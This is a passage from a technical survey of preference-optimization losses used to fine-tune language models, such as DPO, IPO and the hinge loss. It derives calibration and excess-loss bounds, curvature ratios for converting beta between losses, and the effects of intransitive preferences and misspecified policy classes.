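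One direction follows from the slope of the expected loss at zero, which is $(2p-1)f'(0)$ if $f$ is differentiable there. When most annotators prefer A and $f'(0)<0$, this slope is negative, so the expected loss falls as $x$ increases from zero. Since the expected loss is convex, it can't be lower anywhere to the left of zero than it is at zero.

Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which differentiability matters a good deal. Let $f(x)=e^{-2x}$ for $x\le0$ and $f(x)=e^{-x}$ for $x>0$. This loss is strictly convex and always falls as the margin for the chosen response grows, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Moving $x$ slightly to the right of zero changes the expected loss at a rate of $-p+2(1-p)=2-3p$, which is positive for any $p$ below two thirds. By symmetry, moving left also raises it for any $p$ above one third. The minimizer is therefore exactly zero whenever the majority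 is smaller than two thirds, so a policy trained to the optimum of this loss would not learn a 60% preference, however many annotators confirmed it.

The hinge loss also has a corner, but at $x=1$. At zero it is differentiable with a slope of −1, so it meets the theorem's condition. Tang and colleagues quote a version of the theorem that assumes a continuously differentiable $f$. This excludes the hinge loss, although they apply the conclusion to every loss on their list. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem requires differentiability only at zero, so it covers the hinge loss. It doesn't cover the Savage loss, which isn't convex, but the calculation above shows that the Savage minimizer has the right sign.

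Calibration is a weak requirement that all six losses meet, so it gives no reason to choose among them. It only rules out badly designed losses, such as the example with the corner at zero.

### From excess loss to preference accuracy

No training run reaches the minimizer, so a guarantee that covers nearly optimal policies would be more useful. Wills and colleagues give one for DPO, bounding how far such a policy can be from getting the signs right. They measure this with *contextual preference accuracy*. On a pair where annotators prefer A with probability $p$, a policy scores $p$ if its margin for A over B is positive, $1-p$ if negative, and one half if zero. The accuracy is the average score over pairs. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the accuracy starts at 50% for any dataset. The highest possible accuracy is the average size of the majority. For example, if half the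 pairs have a 60% majority and half a 90% majority, no policy can exceed 75%.

Write $P$ for the policy's accuracy, $P^*$ for the best possible accuracy, $L$ for the policy's expected logistic loss and $L^*$ for the lowest possible loss. Then

$$P^*-P\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}.$$

The proof compares the predicted preference $q=\sigma(x)$ with the true one.

1. On a single pair, the excess logistic loss equals the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $p$ and one with probability $q$.
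2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, limits the gap $|p-q|$ to the square root of half that divergence.
3. The policy loses accuracy only if $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half or $q$ is exactly one half. The accuracy it loses is then at most $2|p-q|$.
4. On each pair, the lost accuracy is therefore at most the square root of twice the excess loss. The bound survives averaging over pairs because the square root is concave.

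Wills and colleagues present the inequality as a standard result, which goes back to work by Zhang and by Bartlett and colleagues, and they add an interpretation of it in terms of a policy.

In the worst case, the bound is nearly exact. Suppose every pair has a 60% majority and the policy has a tiny margin in the wrong direction on all of them. The excess loss is 0.020, which limits the shortfall to 20.1 percentage points, and the true shortfall is 20. But a large excess loss doesn't always reduce accuracy. If every majority is 90% and the policy predicts 51%, the excess loss is 0.35, yet accuracy is perfect because the policy still favors the majority choice on every pair. Since the bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one percentage point requires training to come within 0.00005 of the optimal loss.

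Bartlett and colleagues derive the corresponding bounds for other losses. For the hinge loss, the shortfall is at most the excess loss. For the squared and truncated squared losses, it is at most the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.0001 therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 points for the hinge loss, 1 point for the squared loss and 1.4 points for the logistic loss. The tighter bound doesn't make the hinge loss the most accurate choice, because one loss may need more data than another to reach the same excess. Bartlett and colleagues also show that strictly convex losses can converge faster when few pairs have preferences close to an even split.

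### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of text

A policy with perfect contextual preference accuracy may write worse text than the model it started from. The measure depends only on the signs of the margins, and a favored response with a positive margin can be less likely than the other response, or less likely than it was before training. For example, the policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) from the previous section scores perfectly on the one pair in its dataset, although it rarely produces either response. Wills and colleagues say that the measure doesn't show that a policy generates better responses.

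Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn this into a general argument about evaluation. They set two requirements for any score of a model. First, if the model and its opponent each always give one fixed response, the score should be higher when annotators are more likely to prefer the model's response. Second, the score of a mixture of two models should be the average of their scores, weighted by the mixture proportions, so that each response counts as often as the model produces it. They prove that only a form of win rate against a chosen opponent meets both requirements, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second because it gives full weight to responses the model may almost never write.

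The DPO loss has the same defect, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. An update can improve the ranking of two responses in the dataset while shifting more probability to bad responses outside it. Drawing fresh responses from the model during training removes this cause, but a lower loss still does not always mean a higher win rate, because the loss on a pair depends on the model's predicted preference as well as the annotators' preference. The same objection applies to the other offline losses. Zhang and Ranganath advise selecting checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

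The inequality from the last subsection links the DPO loss to one property of the policy. Showing that this property leads to good output requires a different kind of evidence.

### When margins are differences of scores

The analysis so far gives each pair its own margin, but a policy's scaled margins are differences between implicit rewards, with one reward per response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this constraint doesn't affect the logistic loss, because the log-odds are already differences of scores, and DPO recovers the true scores up to a constant. But the constraint can keep the squared loss from reaching its targets, $2p-1$. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. The preference probabilities are 73% for each neighboring pair and 88% for the outer pair, so the targets are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76. No three scores can fit these targets, because the outer margin must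 equal the sum of the two neighboring margins, which is 0.92.

The squared loss then settles on a compromise, which has a closed form if both responses in a pair are independent draws from the data distribution $\mu$. By the identity given earlier for its expected value, the problem is to choose scores $s$ that minimize the average of $\big(s(y)-s(y')-(2p(y,y')-1)\big)^2$, where $p(y,y')$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s(y)$ to zero gives

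$$s(y)=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y,y')\big]+\text{constant}.$$

This is the doubled win rate from the previous section, and Tang and colleagues point out that it requires no assumption about the structure of preferences.

The win rate is an average over $\mu$, so IPO's result depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. Suppose 80% of the responses in the data are the weakest of the three and 10% are each of the others. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO then gives the middle response a margin of 4.5 over the weakest and the best response a margin of 3.3 over the middle one. If 80% of the responses are the best one instead, the two margins swap, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. DPO's margins are both 10 in either case. No value of $\beta$ removes this difference between the losses. In this example it favors DPO, whose assumption about preferences is true by construction.

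The calibration theorem treats each pair separately, so it doesn't guarantee the right sign on every pair when no set of scores fits all the pairwise minimizers. Tang and colleagues list closed-form scores only for the logistic and squared losses.

### When the link is unknown

DPO's advantage in that example depends on a logistic link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows the link to be any cumulative distribution function. Annotators still prefer the response with the higher reward more often, and the probability still depends only on the difference in reward. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed limit on divergence from the reference policy. Because that limit sets the overall scale, training only has to recover the margins up to a common factor.

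None of the losses in the table achieves this for every link. One link in Kallus's experiments averages two steep logistic curves, one shifted left by 1.5 and the other right by 1.5. Under this link, a reward difference of 1 produces a 56% preference and a difference of 2 produces 94%, so the correct margins are in the ratio 1 to 2. DPO's minimizers are 0.24 and 2.76, a ratio of 1 to 11.5. IPO's are in a ratio of about 1 to 7.4, and the hinge loss's are equal. All three losses give margins with the correct signs but lead to the wrong policy at any $\beta$.

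Kallus describes DPO as a logistic substitute for matching signs, and notes that a policy that matches every sign is optimal for *some* reward that orders each pair correctly, though perhaps not for the true one. To learn about sizes as well, one of Kallus's methods compares each pair's margin with the margins of other pairs, not only with zero. With margins measured as the second response over the first, the method maximizes the probability that a random pair in which the annotator chose the second response has a larger margin than a random pair in which the annotator chose the first.

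Like the 0-1 loss, the criterion is a step function that gradient methods can't optimize, so a practical version substitutes the logistic loss. If the link is symmetric, the objective becomes the average of $\log(1+e^{-(\rho_i+\rho_j)})$ over all combinations of pairs $i$ and $j$, whereas DPO with $\beta=1$ averages $\log(1+e^{-\rho_i})$. Kallus then bounds the error in the policy in three steps. If the logistic loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, the shortfall in the ranking criterion is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. After allowing for a common factor, the squared error in the margins is at most proportional to that shortfall, so the error itself is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The error in the policy is at most proportional to the error in the margins.

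This result bounds the error in the policy itself, whereas Wills and colleagues' inequality covers only the signs, but the bound is weak. Halving it requires reducing the excess loss sixteenfold, and its constants are unknown. Kallus calls it a conservative worst case that improves when preferences are less noisy. The result also assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that any two sets of margins that order all pairs the same way differ only by a constant factor. It applies to the pairs-of-pairs objective, not to DPO.

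Kallus's simulations show how a wrong link affects performance with finite data. With 1,000 preference pairs and ten possible responses per prompt, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO's reward at a fixed KL budget fell as the link departed from logistic. The pairs-of-pairs objective was robust to small departures but also deteriorated under large ones, since it too relies on a logistic loss. A method that estimated the link during training did best throughout. An experiment on the language model Qwen3-0.6B followed the same pattern, but Kallus treats it as qualitative evidence only because it had four repetitions.

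## Local theory: loss curvature and regularization strength

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, training would end at the population minimizers. A real run starts with every margin at zero and may stop while the model is still close to the reference policy. In that region, only the slope and curvature of a smooth loss at zero matter, and their values give a rule for converting $\beta$ from one loss to another.

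### Expanding the loss around the reference policy

Tang and colleagues replace $f$ with its second-order Taylor expansion, the parabola with the same value, slope and curvature at zero. Averaging over the preference pairs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]\;\approx\;f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+f''(0)\,\beta^2\cdot\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The linear term falls as the mean margin rises, because $f'(0)<0$, so minimizing it shifts probability toward the preferred responses. The quadratic term contains the *dataset penalty*, half the mean squared margin over the training pairs (Tang and colleagues call it the $\mu$-weighted squared loss). The penalty is zero at the reference policy and grows as a margin moves away from zero in either direction, so it keeps the model near its starting point. Unlike the KL divergence, it uses only responses in the dataset.

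In DPO, the penalty comes from the curvature of the logistic loss rather than from a separate term. The gradient of this loss with respect to a pair's margin shrinks in magnitude as the margin grows.

Dividing the expansion by $|f'(0)|\beta$ doesn't move its minimum, and dropping the constant leaves

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+\kappa\beta\cdot\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho^2],\qquad \kappa=\frac{f''(0)}{|f'(0)|}.$$

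The number $\kappa$ is the *curvature ratio*. Near the reference policy, training maximizes the mean margin minus $\kappa\beta$ times the dataset penalty. This objective resembles the RLHF objective, which is reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The loss function affects the trade-off between margin and penalty only through $\kappa$.

Completing the square in the original expansion gives

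$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]\;\approx\;\frac{f'(0)^2}{2f''(0)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\kappa\beta\rho-1)^2\big]+\text{constant}.$$

This is the IPO loss with $\kappa\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Any loss with a negative slope and a positive second derivative at zero therefore acts like IPO at first.

The squared loss must be computed for each pair before averaging. An intermediate line in Tang and colleagues' derivation averages first, although their final formula is correct. With $\kappa\beta=0.1$, margins of 30 and −10 give an average loss of 4. Averaging the margins first gives 10, which would make the loss zero even though the model ranks one of the two pairs wrongly.

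### Converting β between losses

For the logistic loss, $f'(x)=-1/(1+e^x)$ and $f''(x)=e^x/(1+e^x)^2$. At zero these are $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, so the curvature ratio is $\tfrac12$. The table gives the same calculation for all six losses. Its last two columns show the $\beta$ that matches the squared loss at $\beta=0.1$, and the initial slope with respect to $\rho$ at that $\beta$.

| Loss | $f'(0)$ | $f''(0)$ | Curvature ratio $\kappa$ | Matching $\beta$ | Initial slope in $\rho$ |
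|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Truncated squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | None | −β |

Two smooth losses act alike near the reference policy when their values of $\kappa\beta$ are equal, so DPO at $\beta=0.2$ corresponds to IPO at $\beta=0.1$. The curvature ratio determines where the parabola has its minimum, but matched losses still begin approaching that minimum at different speeds under plain gradient descent, because their initial slopes differ by up to a factor of four.

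This conversion applies in addition to the one between IPO conventions. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) both use the convention in which IPO's $\beta$ is half of Tang and colleagues', so the local match for DPO at $\beta=0.1$ is IPO at 0.025. Using 0.1 for both gives IPO four times DPO's local regularization strength.

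*Margin Adaptive DPO* describes IPO as setting the same target margin for every pair, regardless of the true difference in reward. By the expansion, every smooth loss has such a target near the reference policy, at $\rho=1/(\kappa\beta)$. However, the target applies to each label, and opposing labels on the same pair average out, as in the derivation of IPO.

Multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the curvature ratio unchanged, but compressing the loss along the margin axis does not. For example, $\log(1+e^{-2x})$ has a ratio of 1, twice that of the ordinary logistic loss. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, used this fact to explain the boosting algorithm AdaBoost as a form of logistic regression. They showed that the exponential loss and the logistic loss at doubled scale agree to second order, apart from a constant:

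$$e^{-x}\approx 1-x+\tfrac12x^2,\qquad \log(1+e^{-2x})\approx\log2-x+\tfrac12x^2.$$

A developer can therefore remove a difference in curvature ratio between smooth losses by changing $\beta$. To second order, no other difference between these losses affects which policy is best.

The rule doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which is linear up to $x=1$, so its second derivative at zero is zero and the expansion contains no penalty. The hinge loss does restrain the margin, because its gradient is zero beyond $x=1$, but a Taylor expansion at zero doesn't capture the corner at 1. The ratio of zero would wrongly imply that the loss never restrains the margin at any $\beta$. Tang and colleagues therefore exclude SLiC from this part of their analysis.

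The corner of the hinge loss at $x=1$ affects training once the margins have spread out. Each pair abruptly stops contributing to the gradient when it passes the corner, but pairs pass at different times, so the average push weakens gradually. The curvature of the average loss depends on how many pairs are near the corner. None are near it at the start, so the hinge loss provides regularization only later in training.

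### The ratio and the population minimizer

The curvature ratio also has a meaning in the exact theory. For a smooth loss, the population minimizer $x(p)$ satisfies the first-order condition from the previous section:

$$p\,f'(x)=(1-p)\,f'(-x).$$

At $p=\tfrac12$ the minimizer is zero if the loss curves upward there. Differentiating both sides with respect to $p$ and then setting $p=\tfrac12$ and $x=0$ gives

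$$f'(0)+\tfrac12f''(0)\,x'(\tfrac12)=-f'(0)-\tfrac12f''(0)\,x'(\tfrac12),$$

and therefore

$$x'(\tfrac12)=\frac{2\,|f'(0)|}{f''(0)}=\frac{2}{\kappa}.$$

The curvature ratio is 2 divided by the slope of the population minimizer at an even split ($p=\tfrac12$). For the logistic loss, the minimizer is the log-odds, which has a slope of 4 there, so the ratio is $\tfrac12$. For the squared loss, the minimizer is $2p-1$, which has a slope of 2, so the ratio is 1. The hinge loss's minimizer jumps from −1 to 1 at an even split, which is consistent with a ratio of zero.

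Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015), in *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates*, proved this relation in reciprocal form for classification losses. They wanted to measure the margin that a loss requires. For the hinge loss, this is the position of the corner, but the logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so they have no obvious endpoint. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos therefore defined the *loss margin* as $1/\kappa$, the position of the minimum of the loss's second-order expansion, which is 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. For twice-differentiable losses whose population minimizer can be inverted to recover the preference probability, they proved that the loss margin equals half the slope of that minimizer at an even split.

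Every twice-differentiable loss with the log-odds as its minimizer therefore has a curvature ratio of $\tfrac12$. This explains why the logistic and Savage losses share a ratio although one is convex and the other isn't. Someone designing a new loss to recover log-odds can change how it treats pairs far from zero, but not its local regularization strength. In Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos's more general analysis, the minimizer and a second function together determine a loss of this class. The minimizer fixes the curvature ratio, and the second function governs behavior at large margins. For instance, AdaBoost gives exponentially large weights to badly misclassified examples, whereas the weights in its logistic counterpart level off.

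Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also use the term "regularization strength," but in the opposite direction to Tang and colleagues, who cite their paper without mentioning the reversal. In the cited paper, a classifier converts a prediction $x$ into an estimated probability, and a loss regularizes more strongly if an error in $x$ changes that probability less. Near a probability of one half, an error of 0.4 in $x$ changes the estimate by 0.1 under the logistic loss and by 0.2 under the exponential loss, so by this measure the logistic loss regularizes more strongly.

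For a language model, by contrast, errors in the observed preferences cause errors in the margin. Suppose annotators are evenly split on a pair, so the correct margin is zero, but by chance 55% of the recorded votes favor one response. At $\beta=0.1$, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of 2, and the squared and exponential losses are lowest at a margin of 1. A low curvature ratio therefore makes the policy more sensitive to sampling noise in the labels, unless the developer compensates with a larger $\beta$.

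### How far the conversion holds

With unlimited labels, the accuracy of the conversion depends on how one-sided the preferences are. The table compares four losses that all have $\kappa\beta=0.05$. Three are from the earlier list, and the fourth, $|1-x|^{1.5}$, belongs to the family of power losses between the hinge and the log-odds. Its curvature ratio is $\tfrac12$, like that of the logistic loss. Each entry is the margin $\rho$ that minimizes the corresponding loss.

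| Majority | Logistic, $\beta=0.1$ | Exponential, $\beta=0.05$ | Squared, $\beta=0.05$ | $\lvert1-x\rvert^{1.5}$, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 22 | 16 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 46 | 20 | 10 |

As the exact theory showed, the exponential loss matches DPO at every majority size, while the squared loss matches it closely only for narrow majorities, with a margin gap of under 2% at a 60% majority and 9% at 75%. The power loss is the clearest example of the local approximation failing at large majorities. It has the same curvature ratio as the logistic loss and needs no conversion of $\beta$, but at a 99% majority its margin is less than a quarter of the logistic loss's.

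When every annotator prefers the same response, the quadratic expansion has a minimum but the logistic loss does not. The expansion's minimum is at $x=2$, or $\rho=20$ with $\beta=0.1$. The slope of the loss there is −0.12, about a quarter of its initial size, and it never reaches zero. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos use the expansion's minimum only to define a scale, so this does not affect their result. But $1/(\kappa\beta)$ is not the margin at which DPO will settle on such a pair.

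A simplified model of training on a single pair lets us calculate how soon the difference appears. In this model, the scaled margin $x$ grows at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss, which is $1/(1+e^x)$ for the logistic loss and $\tfrac12-\tfrac14x$ for its parabola. With $x=0$ at time $t=0$, the solutions are $x+e^x=t+1$ for the logistic loss and $x=2(1-e^{-t/4})$ for the parabola.

| Time $t$ | Logistic loss | Its parabola |
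|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 2.90 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.00 |

The two paths are nearly the same up to a scaled margin of about 1, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, so the range includes many ordinary disagreements. The parabola approximates the logistic loss unusually well because that loss has no cubic term at zero. The exponential loss has a cubic term, and its parabola has zero slope at $x=1$, where the actual loss still has 37% of its initial slope.

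Tang and colleagues say that the expansion is valid when the margin is small, meaning that the policy hasn't moved far. Strictly, only the scaled margin $x$ has to be small, so the expansion can be accurate even when the policy has moved far. With $\beta=0.01$, a margin of 30 gives $x=0.3$, and the quadratic approximation to the logistic loss is almost exact, although the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of $e^{30}$.

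### β also changes the size of the steps

The conversion rule treats $\beta$ as the strength of the dataset penalty. In the usual form of the DPO loss, $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, which is $-\beta/2$ with respect to the margin at the start of training. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty relative to the linear term but also makes the first steps smaller.

Kruzhilov measured this on the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Across a twentyfold range of $\beta$, the initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. After training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$. At still lower values of $\beta$ the divergence fell, and the model with the smallest $\beta$ barely moved from the reference.

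A simple stopping model gives the same pattern. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the slope with respect to $\rho$ drops below some small number $\varepsilon$. For DPO this happens at

$$\rho=\frac1\beta\log\!\left(\frac\beta\varepsilon-1\right).$$

If $\beta\le2\varepsilon$, the slope is too small at the start and training makes no progress. The margin at which training stops is largest near $\beta=4.6\,\varepsilon$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. In Kruzhilov's runs, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.0006. This value was estimated from the same experiments the model is meant to explain, so the agreement supports the shape of the curve more than the particular number.

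Under plain gradient descent, the effect of $\beta$ on IPO's training speed depends on how the loss is written. In Tang and colleagues' form, the initial slope is $-2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ slows training down, whereas in the form $(\rho-\tfrac1{2\beta})^2$ the slope is $-1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ speeds it up.

Kruzhilov's remedy for DPO is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant. The initial slope is then $-\tfrac12$ for every $\beta$, the curvature at zero is $\beta/4$, and the minimizer is unchanged. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos had already used the same loss, up to that constant, for boosting, as the tunable logistic loss $\sigma\log(1+e^{-x/\sigma})$ with $\sigma=1/\beta$. On a letter-recognition task, reducing the training set from 4,000 examples to 1,000 raised their best $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2, equivalent to lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5. They scored those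 classifiers on error rate, which depends only on the signs of the margins, so the finding gives little guidance for a policy whose behavior depends on the size of its margins.

Most developers won't notice the effect on step size, because Adam largely cancels it. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude plus a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. If $\beta$ is so small that this constant dominates, Adam no longer cancels the effect. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens when $\beta$ is below about $10^{-5}$ in one setup and $10^{-6}$ in another, whereas typical values for DPO lie between 0.01 and 0.2.

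The loss value doesn't show whether two runs are well matched. In one of Kruzhilov's comparisons, runs at $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.02$ with different learning rates had almost identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 14 percentage points. A developer converting $\beta$ from one loss to another should compare the margins or the KL divergence instead.

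### Predictions

The local theory predicts that DPO needs twice the $\beta$ of IPO for the same strength of regularization, in Tang and colleagues' units. Tang and colleagues also argue from the right tail, the shape of the loss at large positive margins, that the squared, hinge and truncated squared losses regularize more strongly than the other three at a fixed $\beta$. The squared loss pushes margins beyond $x=1$ back, while the hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing there.

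Friedman and colleagues considered this upward turn of the squared loss a defect. In their boosting experiments, squared error worked quite well but did worse than losses that always decrease, and they attributed the difference to its penalty on predictions that are "too correct." When training a language model, that penalty keeps the policy from drifting on pairs it already ranks correctly.

The two arguments agree for some losses and conflict for others:

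| Loss | Predicted $\beta$ from curvature, to match squared loss at 0.1 | Prediction from the right tail |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.2 | Above 0.1 |
| Savage | 0.2 | Above 0.1 |
| Exponential | 0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| Truncated squared | 0.1 | About 0.1, with weaker control past the target |
| Hinge | No prediction | Below the logistic loss's $\beta$ |

The exponential loss is the most informative case because it should behave like the squared loss based on its curvature but like the logistic loss based on its tail. Tang and colleagues' experiments later found that it behaves like the logistic loss. The conflict disappears if the margins stay small, so if the exponential and squared losses give different results at the same $\beta$, the margins have grown too large for the expansion to apply.

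The theory also predicts that the choice of loss should matter least when $\beta$ is very small and training is short, because scaled margins then stay close to zero on most pairs and the linear term dominates. That term is the same for all six losses up to a constant factor. With an optimizer that cancels such factors, all six losses should produce nearly the same model after the same number of steps. This includes the hinge loss, for which the curvature ratio gives no usable $\beta$.

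## Theory for restricted models and inconsistent preferences

The calibration theorem assumes that the model can assign any margin to each pair of responses, but a language model is restricted in two ways. Its scaled margins are differences between scores, so they constrain one another, and a network of limited size may be unable to separate two similar responses by much. Under either restriction, the model with the lowest achievable loss may not rank responses best.

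### Preferences that no scores can fit

For a given prompt, let $g(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. To measure how far these log-odds are from being differences of scores, Wills and colleagues take three responses and add up the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\text{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=g(y_1,y_2)+g(y_2,y_3)+g(y_3,y_1).$$

If $g$ is a difference of scores, each score appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and the curl is zero. The *triangle-curl* $I$ is the average squared curl over three independent draws from the response distribution. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

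Suppose A, B and C are equally common responses. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A, the preferences form a cycle. All three log-odds are 1, so the curl is 3. In the earlier example, where 73% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the ranking is consistent, but the curl is still $1+1-1=1$. Three independently drawn responses are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero otherwise, so $I$ is 2 for the cycle and 0.22 for the consistent ranking.

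Wills and colleagues use $I$ to bound the excess logistic loss, which is the gap between the lowest loss in a class of score functions and the lowest loss with unrestricted margins:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,I\;\le\;\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\frac18\,D+\frac1{24}\,I.$$

Here $D$ is the mean squared distance between the margins the class can produce and those from the best least-squares fit of scores to $g$. The upper bound holds whenever the log-odds and scores have finite mean squares. The lower bound also requires every true and predicted preference probability to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

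Both bounds follow from the curvature of the expected loss. Even the best-fitting scores leave a mean squared error of $I/3$ in the log-odds. The second derivative of the expected logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error in the margin costs at most one eighth of its square, which gives $I/24$. Within the allowed range of probabilities, the second derivative is at least $\delta^2$, which gives the lower bound. For the two examples, with unrestricted scores ($D=0$) and $\delta=0.2$, the values are:

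| | Cycle | Consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle-curl $I$ | 2 | 0.22 |
| Lower bound | 0.013 | 0.0015 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.074 | 0.0074 |
| Upper bound | 0.083 | 0.0093 |

Wills and colleagues prove that $D$ shrinks toward zero as a standard type of network becomes deeper and wider, if the best-fitting scores vary smoothly. But a larger network can't remove $I$, which depends only on the annotators.

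Changing the loss doesn't help in these examples either. In the cycle, equal scores are optimal for every convex loss, because averaging any set of scores over the three rotations of the cycle makes them equal without raising the expected loss. The reference policy is therefore optimal for DPO, IPO and SLiC, despite the clear majority on each pair. In the consistent ranking, the margins for A over B and B over C are equal by symmetry under both DPO and IPO, so the margin for A over C is twice as large. DPO predicts preferences of 66%, 66% and 80%, which ranks every pair correctly. IPO gives the same policy when its $\beta$ is 0.45 times DPO's.

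Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl in real preference data to future work, so its size remains unknown. Their analysis also excludes unanimous preferences, for which the log-odds are infinite. There is reason to expect some curl. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ separate preference probabilities, while scores supply only $n-1$ free parameters (45 probabilities and nine parameters for ten responses). *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites human judgments among the kinds of comparison data that violate transitivity.

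Some datasets, however, have no curl by construction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two fixed distributions. Pairing a strong model's responses with a weak model's, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, meets this condition. The scores then reflect which model tends to write a response, which may differ from what people prefer.

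When the Bradley-Terry model fails, the logistic fit depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Pukdee and colleagues show that this fit minimizes the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighting each pair by its frequency. In the consistent ranking, if nearly all comparisons were between A and C and the other two pairs were equally common, DPO would predict the correct 73% for A and C but only about 62% for the other two pairs.

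### A policy class that cannot fit the scores

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the complementary case, where preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model but the network can't represent the true scores. DPO again produces a compromise that best fits the most frequent comparisons, and the result can be worse than no training.

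Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform ($\theta=0$). Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO with $\beta=1$ matches this by setting $\theta$ close to 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.85.

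This happens even with unlimited data, exact optimization and a reference policy that covers every response. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward, because it could always keep the reference policy. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction. Replacing the logistic loss would not fix the unbalanced case, since any calibrated loss gives the first response a positive margin over the third and so raises $\theta$.

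Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response and penalizes corrections that would change the RLHF solution near the reference policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO, 47.2% after IPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. These results support the method, but they don't measure how poorly the original policy class fit the rewards.

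### Models that score two responses almost equally

An *$H$-consistency bound* compares a model with the best function in a restricted class $H$, such as networks with limited weights, whereas classical calibration compares it with the best of all possible functions. The bound limits the model's excess ranking error in terms of its excess loss, both relative to the best values in $H$, with correction terms for what $H$ can't represent. *Enhanced $H$-Consistency Bounds* (2024) explains that these terms vanish when $H$ contains every function, and the bound then implies classical consistency.

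Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that no standard loss has a useful bound of this kind for certain function classes. Their theorem extends an earlier result on ranking, which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) also present in *Ranking with Abstention*. The new theorem assumes that for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under every function in $H$. It also assumes that $H$ can rank any single pair in either order and contains the function that scores everything equally, and its proof needs only one pair.

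1. Choose a pair whose scores always differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and suppose the data contain only this pair and every annotator prefers the same response.
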